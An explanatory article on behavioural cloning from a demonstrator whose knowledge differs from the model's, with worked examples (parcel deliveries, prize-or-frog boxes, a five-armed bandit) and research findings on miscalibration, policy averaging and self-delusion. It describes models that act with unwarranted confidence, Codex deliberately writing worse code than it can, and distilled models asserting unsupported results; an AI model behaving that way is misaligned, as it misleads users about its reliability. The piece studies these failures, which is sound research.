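# Behavioural cloning from a human who knows more or less than the model

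## What is behavioural cloning, and how can the human's knowledge differ from the model's?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine-learning model to act as a person acts. The person performs a task many times while a recorder stores each situation and the action that followed. Training then adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the same actions in the same situations. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains models on examples of behaviour and needs no explicit score for success. Engineers used behavioural cloning in the 1980s to steer a vehicle from camera images. Developers of language models use it today to turn a predictor of web text into a model that answers questions.

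The demonstrator is the person whose recorded actions are used for training, and the clone is the trained model. Copying works well when the demonstrator's actions are also sensible for the clone, which they may not be if the two have different information. For example, a receptionist at a small clinic who has known the patients for years never asks their names. A clone trained on recordings of her will not ask either, even though it has no other way to tell who they are.

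In *Alignment research exercises*, a list of a few dozen problems published in February 2022, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how a model might come to behave in a misaligned way if it learns by cloning a human who starts with more or less prior knowledge than it has. He rated the problem two stars out of three for difficulty, though he had not tried every exercise himself. Leo Gao had already given an answer in a 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, where he argued that a clone copies the demonstrator's confidence along with the demonstrator's actions. Roboticists had noticed the underlying mismatch even earlier. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues devoted a section of their 2018 survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, to cases where expert and learner observe the world differently. They noted that a human often has much richer senses than a robot, while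 the robot may record some quantities more accurately and more often than any human could.

### The cloning objective

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write x for the situation as the clone receives it, a for an action, and π(a|x) for the probability that the policy gives to a in x. Among all the policies that the model can represent, cloning picks the one with the largest value of

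Σ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of situation and action. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood: the chosen policy is the one under which the recorded actions were most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse this version of the method and point out that it is also the basis of language modelling.

Suppose that in ten recordings of the same situation, a nurse phones the doctor seven times and waits three times. If the clone phones with probability p, the sum of its log probabilities is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). This is about −7.6 at p = 0.9 and −6.9 at p = 0.5, and it reaches its maximum of about −6.1 at p = 0.7, so the best clone phones as often as the nurse did. More generally, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is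 smallest only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies given its input.

The score does not depend on whether phoning was a good idea, or on what the nurse had noticed the seven times she phoned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, similarly explains that the model learns to copy the expert's path without learning why the path was good.

Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example answers, is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(next token | text so far) over the example answers. This is the cloning objective, with the text so far as x and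 the next token as a. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also describes fine-tuning as behaviour cloning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, call the two methods "closely related", but they give the same formula and attribute the same weaknesses to both.

Fine-tuning is usually one of several training stages, so a finished assistant is rarely a pure clone. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Ouyang and colleagues, who first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations written by people, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. But Gao's post also counts ordinary pre-training as cloning, since a model that predicts web text is imitating everyone who wrote it. Those writers knew a great deal that they did not write down.

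### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the usual example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that group. If it also makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, the second group has no gap, and the average gap over all 200 predictions is 10 points. This average, with each group weighted by its size, is the expected calibration error. Calibration differs from accuracy, since someone who gives heads a probability of one half on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the tosses better than chance.

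Research on calibration mostly concerns the probability that a classifier assigns to a label. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. Gao's title refers more broadly to the confidence on which a model acts, which shows in how often it asks, looks things up or adds a warning, and how often it goes ahead without doing any of these.

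A clone can predict a human's actions perfectly without having the knowledge that justifies them. Suppose a clerk handles 100 orders and asks for the delivery address in 5 of them, because she knows the other 95. A clone that also asks in 5 cases out of 100 has predicted her behaviour perfectly. But if it knows only 40 of the addresses, it proceeds without the address at least 55 times. The statistical guarantee behind the cloning objective is that the clone will assign correct probabilities to what the human will do next. It doesn't cover whether the clone has grounds for doing the same.

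### Four ways in which knowledge can differ

Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that the information is in its input or trained parameters and can influence what it does.

The human may observe things that the model cannot. Osa and colleagues describe a human who moves around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not pick up. The robot learns the detour and later makes it when there is no obstacle. Robotics researchers often create such a mismatch on purpose. They train a teacher program on "privileged" information from a simulator, such as exact contact forces or object positions, and then train a student to imitate the teacher from camera images alone. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from all its observations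 so far. A very good expert can therefore be a poor source of training data, as *Racing the Clock* (2026) points out for robots searching for objects. The teacher in these experiments is usually software, but a human teacher can create the same difficulty.

The demonstrator and the clone may receive identical input while the demonstrator also draws on background facts learned years before the recording began, as the receptionist does. Gao's own example is common sense. A person with more of it than the model will ask fewer questions about everyday matters than the model should. These differences are harder to remove than differences in observation, because adding a sensor would not supply the missing facts. A developer could in principle write everything relevant into the model's input, but Gao thinks this is impractical because so much information is implicit in ordinary dealings between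 people.

A human and a model can have the same facts but differ in what they can work out from them. Gao imagines an environment that offers a calculator with a small penalty for each use. A demonstrator who is quick at mental arithmetic rarely uses it, so a clone that sees the same numbers but is worse at arithmetic will use it too rarely. If the demonstrator is the one who is worse at arithmetic, the clone will use the calculator when it doesn't need to.

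*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of inventory management, includes a deliberate case of cloning a weaker reasoner. The researchers wanted an artificial stand-in for human managers, so they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on human responses, which they said taught it to "unlearn" robotic precision. The training loss fell from 1.92 to 0.35. If the loss is the usual per-token average, measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the human's next token rose from about 15% to about 70%. The researchers wanted imperfect reasoning, but the same training objective would teach it just as readily to a model whose developers wanted the best stock decision.

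**Prior beliefs.** Two agents may also see the same evidence, agree on what it means, and still reach different conclusions because they began with different expectations. Suppose a rash is four times as likely under illness A as under illness B. A doctor in a district where B is nine times as common as A should put the probability of A at 4/13, or about 31%. A model that starts with the two illnesses equally likely should put it at 80%. The doctor begins treatment for B, and a clone of the doctor does the same, whatever it would have chosen based on its own estimate. This kind of difference overlaps with the second, since the doctor's expectations are a summary of past cases, and Ngo's phrase "prior knowledge" covers both.

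Gao points out that a human may know more than the model in one domain and less in another. An electrician who writes example answers may know from long practice how old wiring behaves, but know far less about the published regulations than a model that has read them all. A model trained to imitate her answers could be overconfident about the wiring and needlessly hesitant about the regulations, even within a single conversation. Lowering its confidence everywhere would reduce the overconfidence about wiring but worsen the hesitation about regulations.

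### What "misaligned" means here

The clone does what the human did, while the human would want it to do what suits the clone's own knowledge. The receptionist would say that a newcomer at her desk should ask for names, but she never demonstrated this. This mismatch involves no hostile aim or hidden goal.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, provides a more exact test. It defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B. The researchers placed three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped a little.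 Since Codex could evidently do better, the researchers classed the result as misalignment rather than lack of skill.

Applied to the clinic, A is asking for the name and B is guessing it. The clone cannot greet strangers correctly from memory, so nobody can fault it for failing at that, but it can certainly ask. The other condition is less secure. The clone must be able to distinguish patients whose names it knows from patients whose names it does not, and a model with no usable sign of its own ignorance would fail the test through incapacity. Whether the word "misaligned" fits a given clone therefore depends partly on an empirical fact about that model. (The definition offers sufficient conditions only, and a footnote to it concedes that it has "various problems and subtleties".)

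### Compounding error

A cloned policy may also do well over a few steps and badly over many, a better-known defect that Ngo's list treats in a separate exercise. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation that the demonstrator never entered, and because the recordings don't cover that situation, the clone makes further mistakes. ALVINN, the road-following network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, had this problem. Osa and colleagues quote his conclusion that a network needs training examples of recovery from error as well as of accurate driving.

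*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation for a clone that errs with probability ε at each step of an H-step task and stays lost after its first error. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the clone spends about 37 of the 100 steps lost on average. With ε = 0.001, it spends about 5. For small ε, the average number of lost steps grows roughly with the square of H, which is why long tasks are considered hard for behavioural cloning.

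More demonstrations reduce ε and therefore this error. The same work proves a bound of |S|H²/N for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues obtain a guarantee that need not worsen as the task grows longer, provided that the model is trained with the logarithmic objective, the demonstrator is consistent in the same way, and the total reward has a fixed range.

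But these guarantees assume that the clone could represent the demonstrator's policy. Hidden information, z, is whatever influenced the demonstrator's action but is not available to the clone. The demonstrator's policy depends on both x and z, so in general no policy that depends on x alone can equal it. For example, if a supervisor tells the demonstrator to go left or right, equally often, and the microphone is off, the clone will take the wrong turn about half the time, whether it learns from a hundred recordings or a million.

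Experiments can separate the effects of compounding error from those of a knowledge mismatch. *RAIL* (2026) tested four imitation methods on simulated tasks in which the teacher observed more than the student. The methods included plain cloning and DAgger, a standard remedy for compounding error in which the teacher labels the situations that the student's own actions lead to. When the teacher and student had the same information, all four methods equalled or approached the teacher's performance, and *RAIL* concluded that the mismatch had been a main cause of the earlier failures. Compounding error alone would not explain those failures, because DAgger should have corrected it without the extra information.

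*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method. It measured how a robot's success varies with the number of steps it executes before taking a new observation. Compounding error strongly affected the results only at the smallest scale, 100 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, it mattered less than whether the expert acted on the current state alone. An expert who relies on memory uses information that the current state does not contain.

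## What does the clone do when the human knew something it does not?

The clone guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as a person who knew it. Gao argued this informally in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, and it follows from the cloning objective by a short derivation.

Suppose a delivery firm brings parcels to an office building, where 70% belong at the front door and 30% at the back. Nothing on the labels indicates which door is right, but the staff always know because they know the tenants. They could phone a tenant and ask, but they never need to. The firm records each label and what the staff did, and a developer trains a clone on these records. The label is x, the choice of door (or a phone call) is a, and the door where the parcel belongs is the hidden information z.

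### The averaged policy

Write π_human(a|x,z) for the probability that the human takes action a after seeing x and knowing z. Write P(z|x) for the share of cases with situation x in which the hidden information was z. The records omit z, so anyone who counts the actions in situation x will find action a with frequency

m(a|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) π_human(a|x,z).

The clone learns the human's policy averaged over the hidden information. In the parcel example, it chooses the front door with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, chooses the back door with probability 0.3, and never phones.

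Over many records, the average score of a clone in situation x is Σ_a m(a|x) log π(a|x). By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result in information theory, a sum of this form is largest when π equals m. (The nurse who phoned the doctor seven times out of ten was a case of the same rule.) The ideal clone therefore learns

π(a|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) π_human(a|x,z).

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and call it "policy averaging". Their proof assumes that the learner can represent every policy that depends only on what it sees, and that training finds the best of them. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, give a version for robots that also remember their earlier attempts, with an integral in place of the sum.

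Gao's footnote gives an equivalent way to draw an action from the averaged policy, which is to draw a value of z from P(z|x) and then draw an action from π_human(a|x,z) as though one had observed that value. But the drawn value has no connection to the true one beyond what x reveals. For 30% of parcels, the clone in effect draws "back door" and carries the parcel there as briskly as the staff would, whether or not it belongs there. The two procedures are equivalent only in the probabilities they give to actions, so a network need not contain any step that picks a value of z.

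Training on more records only brings the clone's front-door share closer to 70%, and the probability of phoning stays at zero. A larger network has the same limit, because the fact the human knew is not in its input.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, study self-distillation, in which one language model plays two roles. The teacher reads a problem together with a reference solution, the student reads only the problem, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. They prove that the best student matches the teacher's average over the hidden reference. The loss that remains, which no update to the student can reduce, equals the conditional mutual information between the action a and the hidden information z, given x. This measures how much knowing z would improve a prediction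 of a made from x. For the parcels it is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.61 per delivery in natural logarithms.

A better teacher does not necessarily help either. *PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the task is to write a string of T zeros and ones that are all equal. The student begins by choosing each digit with a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 when T = 10. The teacher corrects the student's strings position by position. It knows the last digit of each string in advance and recommends that digit everywhere, a method that would succeed every time if the teacher wrote the string itself. The student cannot see the last digit while it writes the earlier ones. Averaged over the two possibilities, the teacher's advice amounts to a fair coin toss, which is what the student was already doing, so training changes nothing. (Plain cloning of strings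 that the teacher wrote would work here, since after the first digit the clone could see which one to repeat.)

### What the guess costs

Suppose a phone call counts as a loss of 1 and a delivery to the wrong door as a loss of 10. The staff's loss is 0. The clone takes a front-door parcel to the back in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases and a back-door parcel to the front in another 21%, so it errs in 42% of cases and its average loss is 4.2. The average loss would be 3.0 if it took every parcel to the front door and 1.0 if it phoned every time.

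The clone's excess loss has two parts. Sampling a door instead of choosing the likelier one adds 1.2, and guessing instead of phoning adds another 2.0. A developer can remove the first part by making the clone always take its most probable action. Even without that change, sampling at most doubles the error rate of the best guess, however many doors there are. The second part remains because the clone gives phoning a probability of zero, so no way of selecting among its likely actions will make it phone.

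Real staff are sometimes unsure. Suppose they do not know the right door for a random 10% of parcels and phone about those, and the records do not show which parcels these are. The clone then phones for a random 10% of parcels and guesses for the other 90%, at an average cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.88. Its probabilities are 63% for the front door, 27% for the back door and 10% for phoning. If the developer makes it take only its most probable action, it always chooses the front door and never phones, and the cost falls to 3.0. A visible sign of the staff's uncertainty, such as a smudged label, would make the clone's calls predictable but no more useful, because the clone does not know the door for clearly labelled parcels either.

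| Who chooses the door | Phones | Wrong door | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who always know | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Clone of staff who always know | 0% | 42% | 4.20 |
| Rule: always the front door | 0% | 30% | 3.00 |
| Rule: always phone | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Staff who know in 90% of cases | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Clone of staff who know in 90% of cases | 10% | 37.8% | 3.88 |

The clone's loss is lower when the staff know fewer of the tenants. The best demonstrator would be a new employee who knows none of them and phones about every parcel, because a clone of that employee would have a loss of only 1.0.

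Never phoning can be the right policy. If the share of front-door parcels is q, taking every parcel to the front costs 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the cost of a call once q exceeds 90%. At q = 95% that rule costs 0.5, and even the clone, which errs in 9.5% of cases, does slightly better than it would by phoning. But the clone would not phone at any value of q, because its training takes no account of the costs of calls and mistakes, so it is only by coincidence that not phoning is sometimes the right choice.

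### The same averaging in gridworlds

Weihs and colleagues illustrate policy averaging with 1D-Lighthouse, a row of squares numbered from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle, the goal is at the left or right end with equal probability, and the agent can see only i squares in each direction. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. An agent without that knowledge should pick a direction, walk until an end comes into view, and turn round if the goal is not there. The clone does much worse because it steps left or right with equal probability at every square from which it can see neither end. It learns to do this because the teacher's instructions for each of those squares were left in half of the cases and right in the other half.

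With N = 10 and a view of one square, the teacher needs 10 steps. The sensible search needs 19 on average, because it takes 9 steps to bring an end into view and then either 1 more step or 19 steps back. A random walk takes 81 steps on average to get 9 squares from its start, so the clone needs about 91. These figures depend on Weihs and colleagues' assumption that, in training, the teacher labels situations from every possible walk. If the clone learned only from the teacher's own walks and could remember its steps, it would tend to keep going in whichever direction it first went.

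They also trained agents on a two-dimensional version in which both the student and the teacher had a limited view. They varied the two views separately, trained each combination 25 times, and tested every resulting agent on 200 episodes. Students whose teacher had the same view came close to the best performance possible for that view. Students did much worse when the teacher's view was even slightly wider. The widest differences did not always produce the worst students, which the researchers attributed to the situations in training shifting as the student learned, whereas the theory holds them fixed.

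A second environment, Poisoned Doors, is closer to the parcels because it contains a safe action that the teacher never demonstrates. One of four doors gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it at once. The clone doesn't know, so it opens one of those three doors at random, for an expected return of −2/3, and never tries the code. In the experiment, the best pure imitation method scored −0.59, while a method that imitates only where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice scored 1.

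The loss grows if the clone gets several attempts. Poddar and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the correct door out of three, where the correct door stays the same between attempts. A clone of an expert who knows the door chooses one uniformly at random. After a failure it chooses at random again and may retry the same door, because the expert never failed and so never showed how to respond to failure. On average this clone needs three attempts, while a search that rules out each wrong door needs two.

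### Two senses of calibration

The clone gives the front door a probability of 70%, and the staff took 70% of the parcels there, so it is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster of the staff. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides evidence that large models acquire this kind of calibration. Language models with only pre-training are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The paper attributes this to their low training loss and treats the calibration as a measure of how close the model's distribution is to that of its training text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) instead compares a model's ratings of statements with the share of them that are true.

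In the parcel example, the figure of 70% is correct both as the share of parcels the staff take to the front door and as the share that belong there, because the staff are always right. The miscalibration appears when the clone acts. When the staff walked to a door without phoning, they were certain and right every time. The clone never phones either, but it chooses the right door only 58% of the time. A tenant who has learned to trust that behaviour will overestimate the clone's reliability by 42 percentage points. In the version where the staff phone about a random 10% of parcels, the clone phones as often as they do, but not about the same parcels. Given what it knows, it should phone about every parcel.

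*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why a model should not give an answer only as often as that answer is likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the only alternative is another answer, the most accurate policy is to give the likelier answer every time. The paper criticises research that assumes otherwise when testing whether language models are calibrated. A clone does vary its answers, because its training rewards it for giving each one as often as people did.

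The clone's probabilities alone do not show whether it lacks knowledge, because they can also be spread out when the demonstrator is indifferent between options. With the parcels, the 70/30 split does reflect missing knowledge, since the staff's choice depends only on which door is right. But suppose the building also has two equally good lifts and the staff use either. The clone's probabilities would then be spread over the lifts as well, although it lacks no fact that matters to that choice. The cloning objective does not distinguish between these two causes.

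### Why the failure gives no warning

Gao thinks the worst feature of the problem is that it "fails silently". If the staff had known nothing about the doors and had chosen at random, with a 70% chance of front and 30% of back, the records would have had the same statistics, and training would have produced the same clone with the same remaining loss of 0.61. In that case the clone would do the job as well as the staff did. To find out which case applies, the developer has to check where the parcels belonged, and the records don't include that information.

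Other routine checks also miss the error. The clone's totals match the staff's, with 70% of parcels at the front door and 30% at the back. A supervisor who watches a single delivery sees nothing odd, because the staff would have done the same with some other parcel. In a test on fresh recordings, the clone agrees with the staff only 58% of the time, but this doesn't prove there is an error, because it would agree exactly as often with staff who used the wheel.

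In language models, the lost signal includes words that express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had one model answer 100 mathematics problems that it found difficult, and counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Without help, the model used 182.5 of these words per answer and scored 30%. When its input included the final write-up of a solution but not the reasoning behind it, the model used 159.8 and scored 78%. When its input included the full solution, it used 8.8 and scored 98%.

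The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 written with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers slightly lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 54.79% to 51.04%. Training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.21%. As in the parcel problem, every example was correct, but the confident style suited a writer who had already seen the solution. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing expressions of uncertainty, and note that standard training objectives do not penalise a model for losing them. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the answers written with help were also about a sixth as long and left out many working steps.

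In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted answers in which a model asserts an unsupported result and builds a derivation around it as if it were known. During self-distillation from a teacher that could see the reference solution, these cases rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, averaged over five model sizes, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.56% to 53.24%. They then left the teacher unchanged but gave the student side a complete answer to read as well, so that both sides had the same amount of information. This reduced the unsupported claims late in training by 45% and raised accuracy by 6.22 points, about as much as the original training had lowered it. This supports the view that the difference in information was the cause. However, even at its peak the behaviour appeared in fewer than four answers per thousand, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall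 in accuracy.

### Why it is hard to supply everything the human knew

If the firm printed the right door on each label, z would become part of x and the clone would no longer have to average over it. Gao objects that people leave so much unstated. The staff might tell the developer about the two doors but forget to mention that one tenant is away on Fridays or that the back door sticks in wet weather. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, describe the same difficulty from the teacher's side. The expert does not know what the trainee cannot see, so the expert may encourage actions that are poor or unsafe for the trainee.

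A partial remedy makes the failure rarer but does not change its form. Suppose the firm prints the door on 80% of the labels, and the rest divide 70/30 as before. The clone delivers the marked parcels correctly, but it still guesses with the unmarked ones and never phones. Its average cost falls from 4.2 to 0.84, which is better than phoning about every parcel and might satisfy the firm, but phoning about only the unmarked parcels would cost 0.2. Of every 1,000 parcels, 84 still go to the wrong door, and because nothing distinguishes these deliveries from the other 916, the developer gets no hint that another fact is missing.

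### When both see the same numbers

Gao's calculator case shows that the clone can fail even when no fact is hidden from it. Suppose the demonstrator and the clone both see 47 × 68. The demonstrator works out 3,196 in her head and writes it down. The clone is worse at arithmetic and may be able to tell only that the answer ends in 6 and lies near 3,200, so it could be 3,186, 3,196 or 3,206. The clone has learned that people do not use the calculator for problems like this one, so it writes down one of these with no sign of doubt. It has what philosophers and computer scientists call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

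As with the parcels, suppose using the calculator loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10. Mental arithmetic is then the better choice for anyone who gets more than 90% of such problems right. A demonstrator who is right 99% of the time loses an average of 0.1 points per problem by not using the calculator, while a clone that copies her but is right only 60% of the time loses 4. If she uses the calculator for four-digit numbers but not for two-digit ones, the clone learns to do the same, even though that boundary depends on her arithmetic ability rather than its own.

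The averaging formula needs a small change to cover this case. The two numbers determine their product, so P(z|x) is 1 for the correct product and 0 for every other, and a clone with unlimited computing power would write 3,196. A real clone averages over the answers it cannot rule out. A more capable model could work out the missing product, unlike the right door for a parcel.

Hossain and colleagues make the same qualification about their own theorem, since a sufficiently able student could in principle infer the reference solution from the problem. Ability does seem to matter in their measurements. They cut off answers partway through and had the model continue, with or without the reference solution. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued from failed attempts, it reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the reference and 37% without it. From successful attempts, the figures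 were 99% and 95%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the gap on failed attempts was 17 points, compared with 40 for the smaller model. These two gaps are not strictly comparable, because each model continued from its own failures.

Gao expected miscalibration to persist even in superhuman models, because the cloning objective does not reward calibration. In cases like the calculator, the size of the error depends on how much the model's ability differs from that of the particular people it imitates. As a model improves, the overconfidence it learns from imitating a given demonstrator should shrink and eventually turn into unnecessary caution.

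## What does the clone come to believe after acting on a guess?

If a task continues after the clone's first guess, the clone's next input includes that guess. In the recordings, each earlier action came from someone who knew the hidden facts, so it was good evidence about them. The clone learned to infer the facts from earlier actions, and it does the same with its own actions, which it chose without knowing the facts. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. A self-driving car trained on recordings of these drivers does not receive the forecast, and it may infer from its own high speed that the road is free of ice.

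Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun pointed out this error in 2010. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues analysed it for models that predict sequences in *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report from DeepMind. They call it self-delusion when the model treats its own earlier action as evidence about hidden information. A model's "belief" here means only the probability it gives to something.

### The prize-or-frog problem

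Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert hears where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert heard. Here z is the box that holds the prize, a is the box opened, and o is what the player finds in it.

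A model of these recordings starts by giving each box a probability of ½. Suppose first that it only watches. The expert opens box 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(z=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 on the right is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

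Now suppose the model chooses the box. It has no access to z, so it follows the averaged policy and picks each box half the time. It then adds its choice to the history and predicts what comes next with the same calculation it used when it was only observing. That calculation gives P(z=a | a) = 1 for whichever box it opened, so it predicts the prize with certainty, even though half the time the box contains a frog.

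No recording contains a frog, so the model gives the sequence "open box 1, find a frog" a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero. A neural network would still produce some prediction, but the recordings do not determine it.

### Treating an action as an intervention

A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, because low air pressure causes both. If someone pushes the needle down with a finger, the reading is the same but is no longer evidence of rain. The push is an intervention, which sets a quantity from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. In Judea Pearl's causal calculus, do(a) denotes an action a that someone has set in this way.

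In the recordings, the location of the prize caused the expert's choice. When the model chooses without knowing the location, that link is missing, and its choice is like the finger on the needle. The correct belief is therefore

P(z=1 | do(a=1)) = P(z=1) = ½,

and the correct probability of finding the prize is 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Once the box is open, its contents are evidence in both calculations. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to", the two beliefs are

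P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) P(a|z) P(o|z,a), if the action counts as evidence, and

P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) P(o|z,a), if it counts as an intervention.

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a|z), which describes how the expert's knowledge led to the expert's choice. The second formula omits this factor, so if the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the formula gives probability 1 to box 2. Ortega and colleagues write that one cannot learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects".

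If the model can see z before it acts, the two calculations agree, because the action gives no further information about z. When z is hidden, the model needs to know what causes what, and it can't learn this from the recordings alone. Suppose a stagehand secretly puts the prize in whichever box the player touches first. The recordings would look the same as those of an expert who knows where the prize is, with a prize every time. But opening box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so the probability of finding it after do(a=1) would be 1.

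Control engineers rarely meet this problem. They treat the controller as outside the model, so an action only selects which outcome probabilities apply. A sequence model usually receives actions and observations as a single string of symbols and learns to predict them all in the same way.

### Acting over many rounds

For longer tasks, Ortega and colleagues derive the rule that the clone should choose its next action from

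P(a_{t+1} | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}),

where a_{1:t} stands for all its actions up to round t and o_{1:t} for everything it has observed. If z stays fixed throughout the task, this probability is an average of the expert's policies, one for each possible value of z, weighted by the current belief P(z | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}). As with the averaged policy, the clone can sample from this average by drawing a value of z, here according to its current belief, and then acting as the expert would if that value were true. After seeing the result, it updates its belief and draws again.

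This procedure is Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing under uncertainty. Usually the agent takes the best action for the hypothesis it has drawn, but here it copies the expert, who may be imperfect. Actions based on a wrong hypothesis tend to turn out badly, so that hypothesis loses probability and the clone acts on it less often. Ortega and colleagues cite results showing that the clone's policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

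The rule does not prevent the initial guess, because the first action still comes from the averaged policy. It also doesn't make the clone seek information in ways that the expert never did, so the clone of the delivery staff would still never phone. Vuorio and colleagues add that the rule is not guaranteed to identify the hidden variable as quickly as possible, which may require deliberate exploration.

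### The five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues use one with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The clone has to imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

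They printed three runs of a clone that treats its past pulls as evidence, and three of one that treats them as interventions. Arm 1 is the best arm in all six runs.

| How the clone counts its past pulls | Arms pulled, rounds 1–10 | Arms pulled, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 34333 33333 | 33333 33333 |
| As evidence | 21212 11111 | 11111 11111 |
| As evidence | 55222 25241 | 22222 22225 |
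| As interventions | 14431 11531 | 11411 11111 |
| As interventions | 54534 53323 | 11155 11111 |
| As interventions | 21115 45414 | 51111 14111 |

Two of the three clones in the first group settled on a wrong arm. In the third run, the clone tried arm 1 once, in round 10. It received a reward but immediately returned to arm 2. All three clones in the second group tried several arms and ended on the best one.

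The stated probabilities explain why the first group got stuck. A payout triples the odds that the arm just pulled is the best, relative to any other arm, and a failure to pay out divides those odds by 3. But the expert is 6 times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so a clone that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds by 18 after a payout and by 2 after a failure. Even if the first pull pays nothing, the clone's belief that this arm is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

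In the first run, the clone pulled arm 3 nineteen times and received 5 rewards. The odds that arm 3 is better than arm 1 are about 31 billion to one in favour if the pulls count as evidence, but almost 20,000 to one against if only the outcomes count.

Ortega and colleagues show only six runs of 20 rounds and report no averages, so the runs are an illustration rather than a test. They are more repetitive than the stated model predicts. The expert never chooses any arm with a probability above 0.6, so the clone can't either, whatever it believes. Eighteen pulls in a row on one arm, as in the first run, should occur in fewer than one run in 5,000. The runs may have come from a less noisy version of the problem.

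Vuorio and colleagues tested the same bandit more thoroughly, with 100 pulls per episode and ten independent training runs. They trained a neural network with a memory by ordinary behavioural cloning. Its policy closely matched the one the theory predicts for a clone that counts its own actions as evidence. When the network chose its own actions, it did much worse than the expert. A shortage of data could not have caused this, because the network received fresh recordings at every step of training.

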